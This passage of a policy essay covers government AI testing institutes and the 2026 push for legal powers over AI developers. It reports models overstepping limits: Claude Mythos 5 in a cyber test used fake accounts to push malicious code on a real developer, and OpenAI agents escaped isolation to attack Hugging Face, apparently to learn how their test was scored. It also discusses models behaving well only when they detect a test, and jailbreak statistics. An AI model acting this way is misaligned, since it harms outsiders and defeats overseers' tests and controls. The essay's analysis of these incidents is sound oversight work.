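OpenAI had a reason to present its response favourably, but CAISI knew the facts and could have contradicted it. The episode is good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws that a large company's own staff have missed. It is weaker evidence about whether companies will comply with requests they dislike, because OpenAI could repair the flaws in a day without delaying a product, and could have lost customers by leaving them open. The railway inspectors asked companies for much more expensive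 changes.

#### A harder repair: Claude Mythos 5

It is much harder to tell whether a developer has fixed a model's behaviour. On 4 August 2026 AISI published a report on a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had told the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off and real internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

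AISI was partly at fault because internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time. It has since ended the practice, a change it could make on its own.

Anthropic published an investigation on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI's report, and AISI published an independent one alongside it. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why the newer models improved. Better training may have changed them, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

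The disagreement matters because it affects what counts as a fix. CAISI could check OpenAI's fix by trying the same attack again, because a software flaw is the same whether or not anyone is testing for it. But if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, it will pass the repeated test and still be dangerous. Testers would need to disguise their tests better or look for evidence inside the model, and both require more help from the developer.

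#### Counting vulnerabilities

The government has variously said that AISI has found "a large number" and "tens of thousands" of vulnerabilities. The phrase "tens of thousands" comes from a second written answer, in June 2026, in which Narayan described the largest study so far of attacks on AI agents. The study was apparently a public competition that AISI supported in 2025, in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

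The total included every success, even when many used the same trick. A universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, might also count as one vulnerability, though it could do more harm than thousands of the others. A total of such different findings is a poor measure of how much safer any model became.

### Warnings to users

CAISI has named the models it considers unsafe. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

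CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's agreement because DeepSeek publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. CAISI therefore didn't risk losing future access by publishing harsh results. It also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American products. Its findings may well be right, but a foreign buyer could reasonably ask whether CAISI would describe an American model's failures as bluntly. The Bureau of Mines had a similar conflict of interest.

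There is little sign that CAISI's evaluation changed what buyers did. By February 2025 the US Navy had told its members not to use DeepSeek's products, and Texas and Australia had banned them from government devices. All three acted mostly because of data security, more than seven months before CAISI published its evaluation. The evaluation may have made such bans easier to defend. Private buyers have different priorities, and open-weight models appeal to them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs expected these advantages to speed up the worldwide spread of Chinese models (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

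AISI's main public warning is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which combined results from two years of testing. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In 2025 a model also completed for the first time a task that normally requires an expert with up to ten years' experience. In biology and chemistry, models beat researchers with doctorates on knowledge tests and helped novices succeed at laboratory work.

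The AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a government announcement, reports that the work required increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. This improvement would discourage a casual attacker, though a determined one could still spend a working day finding a jailbreak and then share it with everyone else.

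The institute did not name the two models, so a hospital or bank choosing between suppliers could learn from the report that safeguards varied, but not which supplier had the better ones. American television owners complained of the same problem with the National Commission on Product Safety in 1969. The institute's report was useful mainly to officials and researchers who wanted to know how fast AI was advancing.

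### Other testers and public bodies

The institutes have more clearly influenced how others test AI. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running AI tests. A tester supplies questions or tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and which tools it may use, and sets a rule for scoring the results. Another laboratory can then run the same test on a different model or check the original tester's work.

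*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its tests as an "Engineering Playbook". Other testers didn't have to adopt these tools and could have written their own, so their choice is fairly good evidence that the tools are useful. It doesn't show that any developer made its models safer. Wide use of one tool could also lead many testers to miss the same problems.

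Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Some of them belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested models together, partly to find out why two laboratories running the same test can get different results. AISI has made separate agreements with Germany and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

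In May 2026, Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, brought together researchers from rival countries to agree on which safety problems most needed research. The American and British institutes would find this harder to do. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) was the result. Its steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. China does not belong to the network of institutes, so meetings like this are one of the few ways its researchers can work on a shared agenda with Western ones. But the participants spoke only for themselves, and their list of research priorities places no requirements on developers.

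The institutes' influence on authorities with enforcement power is difficult to trace. Asked how AISI systematically receives information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, Narayan told Parliament that it shares its findings with the departments responsible for that infrastructure. He mentioned cooperation with industry but no system for reporting such incidents. An institute that learns of incidents only from companies that volunteer the information may miss the most important ones.

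In the United States, the administration has intervened directly in model releases. It asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. It also temporarily blocked Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. CAISI's expertise may have contributed to these decisions, but the public accounts describe them as the administration's own. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

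### The letter to the prime minister

AISI had influence in Downing Street before its directors wrote to Andy Burnham. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor as prime minister, on AI. She told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

The directors' letter of 29 November dealt with one case of this problem, recursive self-improvement. AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and if the models eventually did all of this work, each generation could improve the next without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that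 current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published the next day, gives the reasoning. Faster research could bring dangerous abilities sooner, before anyone had measured them or tested safeguards against them. As models do more of the research, they also have more influence on the models that follow. The institute noted that progress could also slow down.

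The recipient of a warning can amplify it and also remove some of its doubt. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and on 30 November he read MPs its central judgment along with the directors' statement that they remained "highly uncertain". He was less guarded in the government's press statement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

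Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He promised to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies, and gave AISI the job of publishing proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. This could be the most important result. Parliament had a tested standard to adopt after Armagh, but AISI has just said that no safety techniques are proven for much more capable AI.

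These announcements had other causes besides the letter. A cyberattack, apparently with help from AI, had forced Britain's pensions department to take services offline the week before. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. He told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government's £500 million for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences was already in the Budget. The letter probably gave the prime minister a useful, authoritative text to quote in support of steps he was already willing to take.

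### Seventeen days without access

AISI lost its place in some pre-release tests that September. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Two weeks later, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

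*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior official's explanation that the developers were "American companies" and that US review came first for every new leading model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, since a leaked model that can find weaknesses in software could expose unprotected systems. But the policy left British testers unable to examine models that could threaten British systems too.

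| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Kelly reports that Anthropic has withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |

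The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal, or at least 32 days, counting from Mythos 5.1. In that time the two companies released three more models, and AISI was apparently excluded from testing them before release (Kelly 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because of American policy rather than in retaliation for AISI's embarrassing report on Mythos 5, published about five weeks earlier. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give international partners access, the White House request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic and AISI published their investigations of Mythos 5 together in October.

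The reversal allowed developers to share their models with AISI again without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It did not oblige them to. AISI has only a handful of developers to persuade, an advantage that also helped the Bank of England and the Takeover Panel, but American developers don't need its approval to sell their models and have much stronger reasons to keep their own government's goodwill. An institute in their home country is safer from this problem, though it may be more exposed to changes in that government's priorities.

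The science department does not seem to have expected the trouble. Its annual report, published ten weeks before the news of the request, listed ten principal risks, none of them about developers withholding models. The closest was geopolitical change, which the department described as a threat to economic growth.

### Secrecy and dependence on developers

AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only selected results. It would leave out commercial secrets and information that could harm national security, and would keep some details of its methods private so that developers could not prepare for the tests. These are sensible precautions. A full description of a working jailbreak would help people misuse a model already on sale.

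But the same secrecy can protect a developer from criticism. If AISI reports ten serious flaws and the developer fixes eight, the public may hear only that the developer fixed flaws AISI had found. Secrecy caused a similar problem at Britain's drug safety committee. The institutes could publish how many serious flaws remained unfixed on the day of release without describing them.

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying a release because an institute advised it to. This may have happened in private, and spending a week fixing a flaw before launch is a delay of sorts, but the institutes' known successes are fixes that let a release go ahead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released after testers had bypassed most of its safeguards. It is not publicly known whether a developer would hold back a valuable model for months on the institutes' advice.

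The institutes also depend on developers for access, technical help and, to some extent, people. AISI's staff could earn more at the companies whose models they test, and some politicians worry about this career path. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how Matt Clifford could take a senior job at Anthropic and stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Clifford had helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. The same small group of experts supplies both the government and the companies, although this case was not a conflict inside AISI, because ARIA does not test Anthropic's models.

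AISI's conduct is some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Its August report on Mythos 5 was bad publicity for a developer it needed, and embarrassing for AISI too. By contrast, the Bureau of Mines, which depended just as much on mine owners, kept its disaster reports secret for a long time.

### The dispute over voluntary testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective". They cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found before release, the spread of its testing tools, its success in bringing technical experts into government, and the similar institutes abroad. These are substantial achievements for a three-year-old body. Parliament might have taken most of that time to write a law on model access, and using it would still have required people who knew how to test the models.

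Others think the arrangement falls short however good the testers are. The parliamentary committee called AISI's work "invaluable", but wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagreed about safety. The events of September had just shown that access was not guaranteed. The committee's view supports legal powers, but it also reflects well on the institute, since there would be little reason to give powers to testers who found nothing.

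CAISI and AISI are public bodies that no developer pays, but a developer can still decide whether they test a particular model, and for how long. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. The federation proposes that a neutral body assign an auditor to each developer, so that an auditor could not win more work by being lenient.

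The two sides mostly accept the same facts but disagree about which situation matters more. When a developer welcomes the findings and can act on them cheaply, voluntary testing appears to work well and quickly, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. The critics worry about developers that refuse access, hide incidents or reject expensive advice. The historical cases suggest that they are right to treat this as a separate problem. So far the institutes have mostly given advice that companies had their own reasons to follow, like the Bureau of Mines' advice on roof bolts.

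Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that AISI can't count on privileged access. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on developers, such as helping to set requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what companies say about their AI. This work would make AISI more resilient but would not replace the tests it lost in September.

### What self-reported successes leave out

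Nearly all the evidence of success comes from the institutes, their governments or the developers. Even the favourable assessment by Cavanaugh and Camilleri relies on public bodies' publications for each of the four achievements. The developers confirm that they fixed flaws, so the claims are unlikely to be invented, but developers benefit from being able to say a government tested their models.

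A list of repairs does not show what would have happened without the institutes. Large developers employ their own testers, hire outside firms and pay members of the public who report flaws, so some of the vulnerabilities would have been found anyway, perhaps a few weeks later. The institutes add most where they know something the company doesn't, for example from classified work on biological weapons, but that is also the work they can say least about in public. The 40-fold improvement in safeguards is similarly hard to attribute to AISI, whose findings were one influence among several. Developers had been strengthening their protections against biological misuse for their own reasons.

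The science department also does not measure whether AISI reduces harm. The department's annual report lists AISI under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator is the share of adults who say they have recently seen something potentially harmful online. That share fell from 68 to 66 per cent in a year, but AISI could hardly have affected it.

The number of flaws found is a poor guide to the number left. When CAISI and AISI test the same model, they could provide a better guide by reporting how many flaws both of them found. If one institute finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, the estimated total is 20 × 15, divided by the number that both found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second.

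| Flaws both institutes found | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated flaws still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a count of discoveries can mislead. In the second case the institutes would announce more discoveries, even though the model would have 15 times as many unknown flaws. The method assumes that the two teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The institutes share tools and methods, so they would probably find many of the same flaws and miss many of the same ones, and the estimate of unknown flaws would be too low.

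## The push to give AI institutes legal powers

During 2026 the dispute over voluntary testing shifted to legislation. Politicians in Britain and the United States proposed powers to inspect AI developers, make them report incidents and shut down dangerous systems. Most of these proposals would give the powers to somebody other than AISI or CAISI. In the most forceful action of the year, US government officials who enforce export law made Anthropic withdraw two models.

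### The export order of June

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. CAISI already had access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the order gave presidential backing to an existing practice.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

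Export controls let officials require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. American law also treats giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A company that serves customers over the internet can't easily check their nationality, which is probably why a restriction on foreigners led Anthropic to withdraw the models.

CAISI and the export officials work in the same department, but CAISI is part of its standards agency, and a separate bureau handles export licences. CAISI, an advisory body, had spent almost two years building expertise on advanced models when the export bureau used a power near the top of the scale, without needing a new statute. In five of the twelve historical cases, enforcement power also went to someone other than the warning-only regulator, but a legislature had usually debated the matter first.

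Export law is an awkward tool for AI safety. Its purpose is to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so it is better suited to a model that could help a hostile state than to one that harms its American users. It also does nothing about models that foreign companies publish. Developers also can't easily tell what would satisfy officials. By contrast, Parliament specified in 1889 what railway brakes had to do. In early November 2026 the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

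The episode may still have strengthened CAISI. A developer that gets a request from CAISI now knows that another part of the same department can take its products off the market. The nuclear operators' institute had a similar advantage, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. It might have done so without the export order, to keep the administration's goodwill, so the case doesn't show how much the order mattered. Any influence CAISI did gain this way could disappear whenever the White House lost interest.

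### Two incidents with AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

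In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A power to block the release of a dangerous model would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test rather than in customer use. An inspector who could examine how OpenAI isolated its agents, and order changes, might have prevented it. The Medicare breach supports compulsory reporting, since the portal's owner did not learn what had happened for about three months. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model also reached real people, suggests that a government tester would need to meet the same containment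 standards as AI companies.

### Bills in Congress

Later in July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited the Hugging Face break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

The bill would give enforcement power to the department, not to CAISI. The department would presumably still need CAISI or a similar body to judge what a system could do. It might also find the power hard to use, as the federal mine inspectors did before Centralia. If many advanced models are arguably capable of catastrophic harm, officials who can only shut a system down may hesitate to act against any of them. They would probably make more use of a power to order smaller repairs, such as better isolation during tests.

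On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, followed with a House bill to create security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the break-in. Three weeks later Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

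Markey's board resembles the National Transportation Safety Board. If it had the same powers, Congress would be responding to an accident by creating another warning-only regulator. The board could still be useful, because an accident investigator establishes what a model did, whereas CAISI's tests predict what one might do. METR is a private body, so it presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate.

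A separate House bill would put CAISI into law. That would make it harder for a president to abolish or rename CAISI, but would not by itself give it power. The Capital Issues Committee of 1918, for example, had a basis in statute but no power to stop a sale. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill from Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and others that would have written CAISI's predecessor into law and had it develop voluntary standards, but the bill was never enacted.

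### Britain's cyber security bill

British politicians were asking for legal powers before the break-in. In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still sufficient. According to Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The chatbot powers did not cover testing the most advanced models and were not given to AISI.

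A few weeks before the break-in, a peer in the House of Lords asked for AISI to have statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

If the peer was right, the developer launched the model despite a known weakness. But AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a law that blocked every model with a known weakness would have blocked them all. A power to delay a launch needs a threshold based on criteria such as how long an expert takes to break the safeguards and how much harm the model could then do.

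By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

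#### What ministers announced

The government set out its own plans on 12 October. Ministers would prepare for major incidents involving AI agents and consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services against them. Narayan argued in a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that ministers would look at how companies could report near misses, and at the risk of AI systems evading human oversight.

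In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first for thousands of mills.

Narayan's example of the factory inspectors supports a stronger policy than the one he announced. The few inspectors of 1833 could enter mills, make rules and sit as magistrates, so they were never a warning-only regulator. They kept their judicial powers until 1844. AISI has none of these powers. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but his message to developers that could not control a system's risks was only that they should not release it.

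#### The October clause

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. It had introduced the bill in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, to update security rules for essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the amendment the modest purpose of helping officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

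Elle Smith read the bill much more broadly. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), she wrote that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. On her reading, a foreign developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

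The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. Smith reads the clause as including inspection, compelled testing and penalties, which would make it an enforcement power. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, though the penalties for AI developers would depend on the final rules. Ministers and the regulators of essential services would hold the power. AISI could supply expertise, much as it does now, but would not decide whom to penalise.

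The clause would also apparently not cover a developer whose model no essential service used, however dangerous the model. OpenAI's agents attacked a model-sharing platform during a test, and it's not obvious that a law on British hospitals and power companies would have applied to that test.

Tabling the amendment created no duty for developers. The government plans to consult industry and then set out in secondary legislation who has to report or test what. Smith complained that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, and expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for members of either House to examine it. Her complaint is fair, since Parliament usually finds it harder to change secondary legislation than a bill. Ministers may reasonably want flexibility because AI changes so fast, but their plan leaves the most important decisions until after the debate.

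### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons business committee began a long-term inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

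Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in British law and policy. The second column of the table relates each gap to the scale of regulatory powers.

| Gap that the committee identified | What filling it would involve |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | A threshold for using any other power |
| No statutory power of access to models | A right of entry |
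| No independent verification of safety claims | Inspection, or compelled information |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Power to order changes |
| No safety evidence before release | Compelled information, or pre-market power if release depends on it |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Compelled information |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to give orders |
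| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Conditions before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Lawsuits and compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Information from the company's own staff |

Parliament could fill several of these gaps and still leave AISI as a warning-only regulator. A legal right to test models would, at least on paper, have protected AISI from losing access in September, but developers could still ignore the results. Mine operators did not carry out most federal recommendations even after inspectors gained the right to enter mines. AI developers have been far more willing to fix flaws than mine owners were, so access might do more here, but it would not let AISI compel a developer to follow expensive advice.

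The gap on containment is the most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. Powers over release came out of debates about ordinary products, where a company's private experiments rarely hurt outsiders. But AI agents with internet access can harm outsiders long before they are sold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore listed controls inside the company separately from evidence before release.

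The committee recommended combining targeted laws with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It thought none of these would be enough alone. The government customarily replies to select committees within two months, so its formal response is due in January 2027, and ministers can reject every recommendation.

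### The fear of losing access

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He added that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having every company and no rules. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a Guardian report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

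There is some evidence on how much regulation delays access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has a broad AI law. If everything else affected Britain and the EU equally, the EU's extra rules would account for the gap of about four percentage points.

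But that comparison may be too reassuring for Britain. The EU has more than six times as many people, so developers have a stronger reason to put up with its rules. A count of releases also gives minor and major models equal weight, but British cyber defenders care most about the few models that can find serious weaknesses in software.

But Britain had already lost access twice in 2026 without passing such a law. It lost Anthropic's models in June because of the export order, and AISI didn't get new ones in September because of the White House's request. Neither decision was a response to British regulation. Avoiding a law may keep developers friendly, but the US government could still cut off Britain's access.

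If AISI could punish developers, they might give it less early access than they do now. The Bureau of Corporations is a precedent, as large American companies had less reason to confide in it once the government had sued two of them. Parliament could reduce this risk by leaving AISI as a tester and giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator, though developers would still worry about what AISI passed on.

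Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. His approach would work with companies that value their British customers, who include banks, hospitals and the government. It would do less about a model its developer kept out of Britain, which criminals elsewhere could still use to attack British computers. Reynolds is right that an international agreement would deal with this better.

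He did not mention that his remarks also weaken the threat of a law, as the Board of Trade's statements to the railways did in the 1870s. Narayan's promise in October gave developers a reason to cooperate, but they have less reason to fear a legal duty when a more senior colleague calls it counterproductive eight weeks later.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and the EU's AI Act gave the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models later that year. The powers legally belong to the Commission, which carries out this work through the office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

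- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to it;
- require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk;
- require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation, whereas refusing AISI brings only criticism. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. These rules give the AI Office strong enforcement powers, but not the kind of pre-market power that the FDA has over new drugs, because developers don't need the Commission's approval before every release.

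The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine developers for breaching them. In the meantime the Commission relied on cooperation and on a voluntary code of practice, which explained how a developer could meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the code, but Meta refused. A refusal like Meta's matters less once enforcement begins, because the duties apply whether or not a developer has signed.

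Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot make an American company offer one there, and it cannot overrule an American export order. Any British law would have the same limits.

The EU created the powers without an AI disaster. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made them famous. As with the Takeover Panel and Britain's banking law, the powers came from European legislation rather than an adviser's failure.

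### Did the incidents act as focusing events?

The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but legislators had fixed the date two years earlier. Because such timing makes it easy to give the incidents too much credit, the table separates measures that responded to them from those already under way.

| Measure in 2026 | Status in early December | Who would hold the power | Connection with the incidents |
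|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Issued; access is voluntary | Nobody gains a power to compel | Earlier than the break-in |
| Export order against Anthropic, 12 June | Lifted on 1 July | Commerce Department | Earlier than the break-in |
| Shutdown bill, July | Proposed | Homeland Security | Sponsors cited the break-in |
| EU enforcement powers, 2 August | In force | European Commission | None; date fixed in 2024 |
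| Gottheimer–Lawler bill, September | Proposed | Standards for companies | Presented as a response to the break-in |
| Human rights committee report, September | Recommendation | A new British body | Inquiry began in 2025 |
| Markey bill, September | Proposed | A new investigative board | Concerns AI-driven attacks and companies like OpenAI |
| British cyber bill clause, October | Needs secondary legislation | Ministers and existing regulators | Older bill, with new provisions on AI |
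| *Guardrails for growth*, November | Recommendation | Depends on the government's response | Mentions recent incidents without naming them |

In the United States, the break-in clearly drew attention and led to new bills. Sponsors of the shutdown bill introduced it the same month and cited the break-in as a reason. But bills are easy to introduce, and the three American bills so far fit the pattern Kahn found after environmental disasters, in which proposals became more ambitious but gained few new supporters. California used existing law instead. It sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

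In Britain the effect is harder to separate from other influences that autumn. The cyber bill already existed, and MPs and peers had asked for powers over AI before July. Former employees were warning about the companies they had left, and AI-assisted cyberattacks were increasing. The business committee's launch announcement emphasised whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials. Still, the October plans covered agents that exceed their instructions, near misses and loss of human control, the subjects one would expect ministers to add after hearing about Hugging Face.

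The Medicare breach could hardly act as a focusing event when it happened, because the Australian government did not know about it. But by November it had led the government to plan tighter rules, and the British committee was probably referring to it when it wrote that agents had "accessed government systems". The breach strengthens the case for compulsory reporting more than the break-in does, since a legislature can't respond to an accident that nobody reports.

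The incidents have worked as focusing events in a limited sense. They put AI agents on the agenda and affected what legislators asked for, much as the elixir deaths led legislators to add a clause on new drugs to a bill already in preparation. They have not yet led to enforcement power for an AI institute. Neither incident caused visible suffering like that which followed Armagh or the elixir, which may be why other business could displace them so easily.

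It is also early to call them failures. By early December 2026, four to five months had passed since the break-in. If a law took as long to follow the break-in as the 1938 drug law took to follow the first elixir deaths, it would pass in the spring of 2027.
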